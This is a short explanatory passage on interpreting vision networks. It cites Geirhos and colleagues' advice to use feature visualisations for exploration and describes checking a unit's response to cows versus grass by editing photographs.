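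Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it, and always alongside other methods. In the example of the cow on grass, the picture suggests that the unit responds to cows, grass or both. Editing real photographs can show which of these is true. If the activation stays high after we remove the cow and falls when we replace the grass with sand, the unit responds to grass.
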